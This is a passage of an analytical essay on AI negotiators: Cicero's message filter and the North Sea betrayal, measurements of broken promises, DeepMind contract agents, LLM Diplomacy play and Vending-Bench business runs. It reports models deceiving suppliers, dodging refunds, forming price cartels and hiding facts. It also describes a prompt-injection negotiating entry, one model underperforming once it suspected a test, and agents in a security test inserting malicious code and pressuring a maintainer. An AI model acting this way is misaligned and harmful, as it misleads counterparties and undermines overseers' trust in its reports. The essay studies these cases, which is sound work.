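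Suppose Cicero plans to attack Belgium, which France holds. It expects a final score of 20% if France leaves Belgium undefended and 15% if France defends it. If Cicero's message is about another part of the plan, France has a 30% chance of defending, so Cicero's expected score is 18.5%. A message that mentions the attack raises that chance to 80% and lowers the expected score to 16%. The gap of 2.5 points is more than enough to trigger the filter. If three of the eight candidate messages mention the attack, Cicero discards all three and sends France a message that is consistent with the plan but doesn't mention Belgium.

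The filter thus optimizes over the listener's beliefs and choices. Brown and colleagues designed the calculation so that "messages affect outcomes only through beliefs", and they say that their filters choose wording that will "influence the partner's policy to be beneficial to the agent". Starting from a true plan limits what Cicero asserts, but not which parts of the plan it reveals. If France wrongly concludes that Belgium is safe, Cicero will have helped to cause that false belief because it improves Cicero's score, which is deception even if every sentence Cicero sent was true.

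Two features kept the pressure on listeners low. The planner assumes that people look after their own interests, so it gives a message little credit for a reply that would plainly hurt the listener. An offer that sounds too good to be true, for example, scores poorly. The selection was also mild. If five of the eight candidates had mentioned the attack on Belgium, two of those five would have survived, and France would still have had a 40% chance of a warning. The researchers rejected the worst messages rather than sending the best one because they wanted to avoid large blunders without restricting the dialogue too much.

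A developer could make this mild selection stronger with the same method and more computing power, by sampling hundreds of messages and always sending the one with the highest V(m). Stronger selection would favor whatever wording the human model predicted would influence the listener most, whether it informed the person or exploited a weakness the model had learned. It would also favor wording that scored well only because of errors in the human model and would not influence a real person that way.

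It is unclear how much the filter helped. Experts compared accepted and rejected messages in 127 situations, and when they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time. The researchers didn't test a version of Cicero that lacked only this filter, so there is no estimate of its effect on the score. Leaks may not have hurt Cicero's play much. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion who worked on the project, recalls that as Cicero became more truthful, it gave away more of its attacks but performed better.

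### Results in the league and in simulation

Between August 19 and October 13, 2022, Cicero played 40 games and sent 5,277 messages in an online league with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It faced 82 people, who did not know that one of the players was an AI. It scored an average of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five.

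The 12.4% is the share of the score that Cicero didn't take, divided among its six opponents. A fairer benchmark is 14.3%, an equal share among seven players, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that. The league included both newcomers and experienced tournament players. The result shows that Cicero was much better than a typical player there, but not that it was better than the best players.

Some of the advantage came from cooperation that the talks made possible. Brown and colleagues counted how often Cicero and another player coordinated a supported move, with one ordering the support and the other making the move. This happened 2.6 times per game, and would have happened 2.1 times if Cicero had kept the orders it planned before any talking. The human players coordinated more often, 3.5 times per game, even though Cicero outscored them.

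Simulations let the researchers remove parts of the program. In each game, one agent played against six copies of another:

| Single agent | Score against six imitators | Score against six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, sending no messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Cicero, sending none and ignoring those it receives | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
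| Imitator | 14.3% | 4.5% |

The imitators copied human moves and messages without planning. Against them, Cicero's score depended mostly on how much it talked. Removing the intents and all the filters did not lower the score, and may have raised it a little by letting more messages through. In the human games, frequent friendly messages go along with friendly play, and the imitators had learned to respond as if the messages caused it. An agent could exploit them by writing a lot. Against other Ciceros, extra messages made little difference, probably because Cicero's planning checks whether a message is worth acting on. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) likewise found that the type of communication barely changed the results in 180 games among Ciceros.

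These simulations show the danger of testing an agent's influence on a crude model of humans. A developer who trained Cicero's dialogue against the imitators would have rewarded it for flooding people with friendly messages. The simulations can't show how Cicero's messages affected real people, who are harder to fool than the imitators and care about more things than Cicero does.

### What Cicero left out

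Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero modeled only how dialogue affected the current turn's actions, not how a message might change a relationship over the rest of the game. An intent is also just a list of moves, so the planner could not select a question, an explanation or a disclosure of information for strategic reasons. The dialogue model sometimes produced these, but only by imitating people.

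This contradicts some of Meta's publicity. Meta's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), describes a program that can work out that it will need a particular player's support later in the game and then plan how to win that person's favor. Cicero could discuss long-term alliances, because the human players it imitated did so, but it could not calculate what goodwill earned now would be worth several turns later.

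The omission also affects the move rule. The value function takes recent orders as input, so its estimates can reflect that a player who has just been attacked may hit back. It doesn't receive the conversation, so its estimates can't depend on whether the attack broke a promise. u_i therefore doesn't include the loss of trust, and λ·log τ_i is the only term in the rule that favors keeping a promise as such. Adam Lerer, one of the developers, later gave this as a reason for not using deception. *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes him as saying that Cicero "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying".

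A program that could estimate that harm might lie less often, but it might also lie at better moments or spend several turns building trust for a single profitable betrayal, which Cicero could not plan to do. Newer systems track relationships explicitly. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), a test setup for general language models, has each model rate every other player on a five-step scale from enemy to ally and record which agreed moves it plans to carry out.

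Cicero's objective was confined to the game. Its score was its share of the supply centers on one board, its anchor policy concerned orders on that board, and a league game ended within two hours. Cicero therefore fits Drexler's description of a bounded service well, and those bounds included all the people it influenced.

Brown and colleagues similarly write that any manipulation through Cicero's intents is limited to plans in a board game. They add that the same technology could be used to teach someone a skill or defraud them of money. A developer who wanted to commit fraud would need different training data and a different score, but could calculate V(m) in the same way.

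## How honest and how persuasive Cicero was

Diplomacy players often lie, yet Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had kept Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the developers, said on Twitter that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" an ally, though it sometimes changed its plans.

Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues read the game transcripts and came to a very different view. In *AI Deception*, a survey first posted in 2023 and published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024 (unrelated to the 2025 paper of the same name), they call Cicero "an expert liar" and accuse it of premeditated deception. They define deception as regularly causing false beliefs while pursuing some goal other than telling the truth, so they aren't claiming that Cicero has beliefs or desires.

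### The promise about the North Sea

Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France, and people played England and Germany. Cicero first discussed with Germany which of them should move into the North Sea, next to England's coast, and the two agreed on an invasion. Cicero then told England it would help defend against anyone who moved there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany to go ahead and remarked that England thought it had French support. Cicero finished the game with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

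Lewis's defense was that Cicero changes its mind, which its constant replanning does allow. Suppose Cicero expects a final score of 20% if it supports England and 19% if it helps Germany attack. It plans to support England and tells England so. Germany then writes that its fleet is ready, which raises Cicero's estimate for the attack to 23%. The attack is now worth 3 points more than supporting England, which outweighs the bonus for keeping to its conversation (1.35 points in the earlier example), so Cicero attacks, even though its message to England was true when it was sent.

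An honest person who changed plans like this would tell England. Nothing in Cicero makes it do so, and its value filter tends to discard messages that would warn England. A forum post, *We need to talk about Cicero*, compares two people who each back out of sharing a flat. One gets a job in another town after signing the lease. The other has already taken a different flat but lets the prospective flatmate keep believing in the plan. Only the second has deceived anyone, although someone who gets the job offer and then keeps quiet for weeks comes close to deception.

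Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain the North Sea case, because Cicero had planned the invasion with Germany before it promised England anything. Lewis's account requires Cicero to have dropped the invasion, decided to defend England and then gone back to the invasion. The forum post describes this as technically possible but an absurd way to think about deception. A more mundane possibility is that the conditional promise didn't contradict Cicero's intent, which is only a list of moves. It's also possible that the promise did contradict the intent, and that the filter for such contradictions missed it, as it missed about a third of them in calibration. We can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the intents behind the messages.

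Either way, England was left with a false belief that helped Cicero, and Cicero's way of selecting messages favored maintaining such beliefs. That is deception in the sense used here. But calling it "premeditated" overstates it if that means Cicero planned a fake alliance in order to betray England, because its planner chose moves and could not estimate how useful England's trust would be later in the game.

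The other examples are more mixed. As Austria, Cicero broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and then explained that it had expected Russia to attack first, which is ordinary play in Diplomacy. In another game, Cicero went offline for ten minutes and told a player who asked where it had been that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. This lie may have won it some trust, as Park and colleagues suggest, but the planner had no way to choose a message for that reason, so the dialogue model was probably just imitating what people write.

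Meta did not contest the findings. It told the news agency AFP, in a statement carried by SpaceDaily, that Cicero was "purely a research project" and that it had no plans to use the work in its products.

### Twenty-four games with people who knew

Park and colleagues picked out striking cases, which can't show how often Cicero misled people or whether it did so more than a human player would. Wongkamjan and colleagues set out to measure both in 2024. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats, for a total of 69 human players and 99 Ciceros. The people came from Diplomacy forums, earned at least $70 for a game of about three hours, and knew beforehand that they would face a bot. The people and the Ciceros sent 27,665 messages in total.

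Before each round of talks, the players entered their planned moves. They marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a suspected lie. The researchers logged Cicero's intents. They also trained a parser to turn English messages into a formal description of the moves discussed, which let a program compare what players said with what they did.

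Suppose England suggests that Germany move a fleet to Sweden. If Germany agrees but its final orders do not include the move, the program records a *broken commitment*, whether Germany lied, forgot or changed its mind. If the final orders include the move and the orders Germany planned before the talks did not, the program records a successful *persuasion* by England.

The researchers checked the program on about 4,800 messages. When it reported a broken commitment, it was right 51% of the time, and it found 71% of the real ones. For persuasion, the figures were 81% and 72%. The main results were:

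| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Persuasion attempts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 7.0% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero, but the figures support this only when counted per message. Cicero sent about twice as many messages as a person, 205 per game compared with 107. Per player, the difference nearly disappears, with each Cicero breaking about 1.3 commitments per game and each person about 1.4. About half of the broken commitments the program reports are false alarms, so such a small gap is weak evidence that people are more deceptive.

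The program also misses the kind of deception that Cicero's design makes most likely. It finds promises about particular moves, looks back only one message, and can't detect a broken alliance or a fact that a player left out. If Cicero talked about something else while preparing to attack Belgium, the program would not flag it. Cicero probably broke explicit promises no more often than the people did, but that is far from enough to show that it was honest.

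Players suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other people. These suspicions are poor evidence about Cicero's honesty, because people are bad at spotting lies. The players marked 162 messages from other people as suspected lies and were right about five of them. They also knew that bots were playing and got better at picking them out as the game went on, so some of the suspicion may have been distrust of machines.

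Players also lied to Cicero more often than to other people. They labeled 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies (273 messages), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 messages). The researchers suggest that players expected Cicero not to hold a grudge.

### A strong tactician and a weak persuader

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but copies of it held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally good. Comparing players in the same seat is more informative. Austria averaged 7.9 supply centers at the end under Cicero and 1.0 under people. For Turkey the averages were 6.9 and 1.1. Italy, which has to coordinate armies and fleets, was nearly even at 4.1 and 3.9.

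Cicero didn't need to be very persuasive to win. People adopted its suggestions about half as often as they adopted one another's. Some of the gap may come from people resisting a player they had identified as a bot, so Cicero may have persuaded more people in the 2022 league, where nobody was looking for a bot.

The 180 games among copies of Cicero gave a similar result. In each game, three copies could send messages and four could not. The three used either ordinary language, only messages about game moves, or random messages taken from old games. Copies that sent only messages about moves did best, gaining 0.2 more supply centers than copies that sent random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centers.

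Jonathan May, one of the researchers, was blunter in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024): "If you pay attention to what it's saying over the game, it's garbage." He added that Cicero's messages don't reflect what it is doing. This seems too harsh, since his own team rarely caught Cicero contradicting its promises and Meta's experts often found its messages consistent with its plans. Even so, Cicero won mainly by choosing good moves.

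Cicero was not good at changing minds, so its record is weak evidence about what a strong persuader would do in the same position, and no reason to feel reassured about one. The record also doesn't show that a program has to manipulate people to win at Diplomacy. A system that can act only through conversation, such as a sales chatbot, would have no tactical skill to fall back on, so it could improve its results only by influencing the people it talks to.

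### When breaking a promise pays

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) studied promises in a simpler setting. Their Diplomacy agents had no language and played only with each other. Two agents could agree on a contract that limited their moves on the next turn, such as a promise not to attack. An agent chose a contract by simulating each option and looking for one that benefited both sides. Agents that could make contracts won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't.

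The researchers then added agents that could break their contracts. One kind, the *conditional deviator*, assumed its partner would keep the contract and chose its own best move in response, even if the contract forbade it. It won two to three times as often as the agents that always kept their contracts.

One defense was to stop negotiating with any agent that had broken a contract. A stronger one was to punish it. After a betrayal by agent j, a *sanctioning agent* i picks actions for the rest of the game to maximize

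V_i − α·V_j

where V_i and V_j are the two agents' estimated chances of winning and α sets how much i cares about hurting j. With α = 1, the sanctioning agent gives up one point of its own chances to take more than one point from the betrayer. When most players behaved like this, conditional deviators won less often than the agents they betrayed.

Next, the researchers tuned a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. It kept its contracts until it could gain a lot from betrayal and the others had become too weak to retaliate effectively. In games where it betrayed anyone, it did so on average around turn 82 of 101 and won 53% of the time. Across all games, it kept 99.8% of its contracts and won only 1.7% more often than the sanctioning agents.

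A system can therefore keep nearly all its promises and still break them whenever that benefits it, so Cicero's low rate of broken commitments doesn't show whether a partner can trust it at the decisive moment. Kramár and colleagues also found that a population of sanctioning agents is not quite stable, because sanctioning others puts an agent at a disadvantage and it can gain a little by stopping.

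They suggest that playing repeatedly against the same opponents would strengthen the incentive to cooperate. This is a problem for the idea that bounded tasks are safe. A system whose task ends has no reason to gather resources for later, but it also has no reason to protect its reputation with the people involved. Cicero's league hid usernames during play, so an angry ally could not easily take revenge in the next game.

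### Detecting a deceptive proposal

Another defense is to warn the person before they act. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's own value function to look for offers that are too good to be true. When player j proposes a deal to player i, their program calculates three quantities:

- *Bait* is how much i would gain by accepting, if j keeps the deal.
- *Switch* is how much i would lose if i keeps the deal and j breaks it.
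- *Edge* is how much j gains from i's acceptance if j was going to break the deal anyway.

In one example, Austria asks Italy to support its army in Serbia but means to attack Trieste, which Italy holds. Italy would gain 0.054 by helping an honest Austria, and would be 0.102 worse off if Austria then attacked. Austria gains 0.011 from having Italy's help instead of an Italian attack on Vienna. A classifier uses these three numbers and the message's text to estimate whether the proposal is deceptive.

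Of 1,000 messages between people, the senders had labeled 80 as lies. The classifier flagged 20 messages, 19 of them correctly, and missed the other 61 lies, mostly because they didn't propose a specific move. Human players had done worse, with about a quarter of their suspicions correct and a fifth of the lies caught. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged nearly half of the messages, and fewer than one in ten of those it flagged were lies, though a current model might do much better.

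A tool like this could make a player think before making a serious mistake, but the researchers have not tested it in live games. It also needs a good estimate of what each outcome is worth to both sides, which is much harder to get for a real investment offer than for a board position. A deceiver with the same value function could use the tool to search for proposals with a large edge and attractive bait.

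### General language models at the board

Cicero needed years of recorded human games and a purpose-built planner. By 2025, general language models could play full Diplomacy from a text description of the board. *Democratizing Diplomacy* tracked the promises of four of them over eight games each, with the model always playing France. One copy of GPT-4o picked out the promises and another judged whether the next orders kept them. The share of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2, and it depended heavily on the kind of promise:

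| Model | Not to attack | To stay out of the way | To join an attack | To support a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 10.4% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Mistral Small | 28.7% | 23.2% | 78.1% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3 | 34.1% | 25.3% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 49.3% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 71.8% |

The paper interprets this pattern as a sign that the models understand when keeping a promise would hurt their position. Mistakes explain some of the pattern at least as well. Support orders have to be exact, the models often wrote invalid orders, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise. A model can keep a promise not to attack by doing nothing, so the first column is the best evidence of real differences in how the models treat their promises. In that column, Kimi K2 broke its promises more than twice as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judges agreed only moderately well with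 one another, so smaller differences in the table may not mean much.

These percentages are shares of promises, while the study of Cicero counted broken commitments as a share of all messages, so we can't conclude from them that language models are less honest than Cicero.

*SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that more than 98% of models' negotiation messages matched their stated objectives. This need not contradict the earlier findings, because a message can match a model's stated aims and still contain a promise that the model later breaks. *SPIN-Bench* also found that OpenAI's o1 held fewer supply centers when it could negotiate than when it couldn't. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the later model o3 clearly beat Kimi K2 without messages, but the two were about even when messages were allowed. The researchers suspect that o3's good relations with its neighbors made it reluctant to take their territory.

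They also tested persuasion directly, in a game where six copies of Mistral Small regarded Turkey as an enemy. They told the model playing Turkey to win the others over by a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness and empathy. A fake administrator's command, inserted into the message, shifted allegiances more than twice as far as any of these methods. The only target was Mistral Small, a small language model, and what works on it may not work on people.

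*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that most work on language models in the game focuses more on who wins than on the negotiations. The models in these tests are much less capable than those of late 2026, so their rates of broken promises are a poor guide to current systems, especially since the 2025 results show no clear relationship between a model's size and how often it broke promises.

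### What Cicero's opponents knew

The website that hosted Cicero's league told its users that it took part in AI research and that some game modes included AI players. It did not tell the 82 people who met Cicero that their particular game included one. In the supplement to Meta's paper, Brown and colleagues explain that they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as a person, and that they expected players who knew about it to treat it differently. In their earlier experiments without messages, several players had said they tried to identify the agent so they could attack it.

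After the experiment, the researchers told all the players what had happened, offered to talk to them, and asked for permission to publish their conversations. Players could refuse publication, but they had no say in whether they took part.

Diplomacy players consent to lies about armies and alliances, but that consent less clearly covers an invented girlfriend, or being an unwitting subject in a test of whether a machine can pass as human. Among the safeguards against misuse of the technology, Brown and colleagues mention rules requiring bots to identify themselves.

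Meta's worry about biased play was reasonable, and the 2024 games support it, since people who knew about the bots lied to them more. But Meta could have limited the problem without hiding that an AI might be playing. Players in the Diplodocus tournament knew that they faced an AI, but not which player it was. League members could likewise have agreed beforehand to a season in which some games might include an AI, and anyone who objected could have stayed out.

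## Agents that negotiate and run small businesses

Cicero won mostly through its moves, but an agent that haggles over goods can gain only through what it says. Researchers at Facebook built such an agent five years before Cicero, and one of them, Mike Lewis, worked on both. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) gave two players a shared set of five to seven books, hats and balls and asked them to agree on a split by text chat. Each player had private values for the items, which added up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they didn't agree.

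### How an agent learned to feign interest

The agent first learned to imitate 5,808 dialogues between people recruited online. At this stage it wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then had it practice against a fixed copy of itself, with its final score as the reward. They also kept training it on the human dialogues, a rough form of human regularization, to stop its English from drifting. The strongest version also planned ahead by drafting ten messages before each turn, simulating five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sending the message with the highest average score.

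Agents that pursued the score sometimes asked for an item that was worth nothing to them and later gave it up as a "compromise". One of the published dialogues had these values:

| Item | Worth to the agent | Worth to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Four books | 0 each | 1 each |
| Two hats | 5 each | 2 each |
| One ball | 0 | 2 |

The agent opened by asking for everything except the ball. The person refused. The agent then said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest, and the person accepted. The agent got all 10 of its points and the person got 6.

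The agent could have opened by asking for just the hats. But then the person might have guessed that the books and the ball were worth nothing to the agent, and held out for one of the hats, which would give the person 8 points and the agent 5. Suppose that after this honest opening, the agent scores 10, 10, 5, 5 and 5 in five simulated conversations, an average of 7. After the greedy opening, the person wins back four books and is less inclined to push for a hat too, so the agent scores 10, 10, 10, 10 and 5, an average of 9. The planner sends the greedy opening because its average is higher.

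Nothing in that calculation mentions lying. The same is true of the training, which scales the adjustment for each of the agent's words by

γ^(T−t)·(r − μ)

where r is the final score, μ is the average score so far, T − t is the distance from the end of the conversation, and γ is 0.95. If the score is above average, everything the agent said becomes more likely next time, including the request for worthless books. The request works by giving the person a false belief about what the agent wants, so this is deception, and nobody had to program it.

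Lewis and colleagues report numerous feints by the agent but give no count. The agent may have copied some of them from people, who also open with inflated demands. However, the researchers describe the human players as generally honest, so the score is the more likely cause.

The agents then negotiated with people who had been told that their partner was human:

| Agent | Agent's average score | Person's average score | Deals reached |
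|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Trained on the score | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Trained on the score, with planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The last agent outscored its human partners but did no better than the plain imitator, because so many people left without a deal. Against the imitator, it had averaged 8.3 points and reached a deal in 94% of negotiations. People would rather get nothing than give in to someone who kept repeating the same demand, and the imitator hadn't learned to do the same. Cicero's developers ran into a similar problem when they tested its messages on imitators.

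### What warmth and dominance did

A language model can negotiate without any of this training if someone tells it how in plain English. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition at MIT in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote such instructions. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent, for about 120,000 negotiations in all. In one scenario, the agents haggled over the price of a chair. The other two scenarios, one between a landlord and a tenant and one between a recruiter and a job candidate, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

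Another model, GPT-4.5, rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warm agents closed more deals. The researchers estimate that an agent with no dominance would reach a deal on the chair about 55% of the time at zero warmth and 73% at full warmth, with nearly the same figures in the other cases. In those other cases, the warmest agents also earned about 260 more points than the coldest, who averaged roughly 1,200. This advantage came entirely from avoiding breakdowns, since the warmest agents earned about 60 fewer points in negotiations that ended in a deal.

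Dominance had no clear effect on whether agents reached a deal. Among agents that did, the most dominant earned about 40 points more than the least dominant, on a base of about 1,800, but slightly reduced the two sides' combined total. Neither dominance nor warmth had a statistically significant effect on the price of the chair. Together they explained less than 1% of the variation in points, so a friendly tone is a small advantage at best.

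A warm agent can also be dishonest. One entry, "Mr. Nice Guy", had a warmth rating of 95. Its author told the agent to thank the other side constantly and act as though it didn't care about its own gain. The author also told it to say that it ran a group of 21,000 people, mostly students, who might buy furniture, and then to offer $0 for the table.

The agent that claimed the most value for itself used *prompt injection*, hiding commands in a message so that the model reading it follows them. Its commands made opponents reveal what they were prepared to offer. It then answered any worse offer with "how am I supposed to do that?", a line from a popular negotiation manual. Its opponents rated the experience among the worst 4% in the competition, which kept it from winning the overall prize. The winner prepared at length before each negotiation and took precautions against leaking its plans.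 It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked near the top both for the value it claimed and for its opponents' satisfaction.

Most of these results come from copies of one model talking to each other. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people held 1,550 negotiations with the agents, and their satisfaction ratings correlated moderately with those the agents gave (r = 0.54). This is some evidence that people like the same negotiators as the agents do, but it doesn't show that people would make the same concessions. A person also would not obey a hidden command.

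### When one side has the weaker model

A shopper's agent will often face an agent that runs on a better model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The buyer's agent knew the retail price and its user's budget, and the seller's agent knew the retail price and an estimate of the wholesale cost. They had up to 30 rounds to agree. To measure the effect of a mismatch, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing below:

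| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Change in amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | baseline |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | +1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | +2% |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | −8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14% |

A weak model therefore cost sellers more than buyers. The last column understates the damage to sellers because it shows only lost revenue, while their costs stay the same. On an item that lists at $100 and costs the seller $70, a 6.1% discount leaves a profit of about $24, and a 17.4% discount leaves less than $13.

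The buyers' agents also made mistakes that weren't caused by a stronger opponent. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its user's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, compared with 0.4% for the best model. The budget is a fact about the user, and sellers learned it by asking. The researchers had told the buyers' agents not to reveal it unless necessary, but many did, and some then accepted a price above retail because the seller had raised its offer to match the budget. Agents with generous budgets also tended to accept the first price they could afford. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest.

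All these models are old now, and better ones waste less. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, the weakest group of models lost 9 percentage points of efficiency, more than half of it through failed or irrational deals. Mid-tier models lost 3.6 points, nearly all through slightly poor terms. The strongest buyers were also better at exploiting a seller who was in a hurry. Better models on both sides should therefore mean fewer failed or irrational deals, but a shopper whose model is weaker than the seller's can still expect a worse price.

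### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the company Andon Labs, tests language models on a longer task, in which a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year. The model starts with $500, finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, sets prices and handles complaints. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and customers can ask for refunds. Its score is its bank balance at the end of the year. In a version called the Arena, several models run competing machines at the same location and can email one another.

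The score counts only money. If the model refuses to pay a refund, it keeps the full amount, and if it lies to get a lower price from a supplier, it saves money on every unit it buys. It also has no reputation to protect after the year ends.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which Andon Labs tested in February 2026, took advantage of both. According to Claude World, a fan site that summarized the results, it got a 40% price cut from one supplier after saying it bought more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it was also buying from competitors. It also made up competitors' quotes. In its review of the year, it listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successes and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars.

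In the Arena, the same model organized its three rivals into a price cartel. Futurism reports that the price of bottled water rose to $3, and that Opus 4.6 also steered its competitors to expensive suppliers and denied it months later. The models made these agreements openly by email, unlike the pricing programs discussed later, which can keep prices high without communicating.

Later models did not improve steadily. Opus 4.8, from May 2026, had mostly stopped deceiving suppliers, but apparently out of caution. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, a post by Andon Labs, quotes the model rejecting a price agreement as "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused, citing ethics and integrity.

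Claude Fable 5 returned to the earlier behavior in June. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer, and it was the only model to propose price-fixing in five Arena runs. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In one run, Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered disguising a price agreement as "market stabilization".

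In further business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collude, a gap that large would turn up about one time in ten, so the result is at most weak evidence of a real difference. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids misconduct that is easy to detect rather than misconduct that does the most harm.

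Claude Opus 5 then earned the highest score up to that time while inventing supplier bids and ignoring refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). It also broke truces with its rivals. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, had proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

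By September the cartels had gone but the lies had not. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers six solo runs for each of the three models and four Arena games, with no collusion. All three deceived suppliers:

- Claude Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. It averaged $9,235.
- GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. It averaged $14,428 and won three of the four Arena games.
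- Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of not telling suppliers when they shipped an order twice. It averaged $10,537.

It's hard to tell how much the lies helped. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that GPT-5.5 had beaten Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds (Blockchain.News, *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena*, 2026). Altman has an obvious interest in that comparison, but Fable 5 also finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 despite its schemes. Because these models differ in many ways besides honesty, a fair test would run the same model with and without permission to lie.

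### Simulated customers and real ones

Nobody lost any money in these simulations, and the models often recognized this. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to a customer because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, remembered details from the research paper behind the test and suspected that complaints and supplier bankruptcies were there to test it. Fable 5.2 responded by placing only small orders and bargaining weakly, and it came 12th.

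A high rate of lying in Vending-Bench may show how a model treats people, or only how it plays a game it believes is harmless. Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, raised this problem in a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) and gave it as a reason for moving to real businesses.

There is still little evidence from real businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It mainly struggled to run the shop competently, and Anthropic gave it better tools for a second phase. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that by that month agents were running seven physical vending machines at AI companies and related firms, where they chose the stock, prices and suppliers and took special orders by chat. People who work around AI are unusual customers, and these agents used much weaker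 models than the models that later formed cartels.

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets models start their own businesses and sell to the public. As of December 2026, one business, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. Another, Santa Picked Up, had made four sales and lost $177. With so few customers, the test can't yet show whether the models would cheat them.

*AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project during a July 2026 cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The agents also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving the code. In October AISI published an account of why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, pursued the attack. A vending agent's score depends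 directly on what its suppliers and customers believe and agree to, whereas the maintainer was an obstacle to the cybersecurity task and not part of its score.

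## Recommender systems that can gain by changing their users

A recommender system can influence people only through the posts or videos it chooses, whereas negotiating agents do so through what they write. But it chooses for the same person day after day, and it may earn more by changing that person than by serving their current tastes.

### Ranking by predicted engagement

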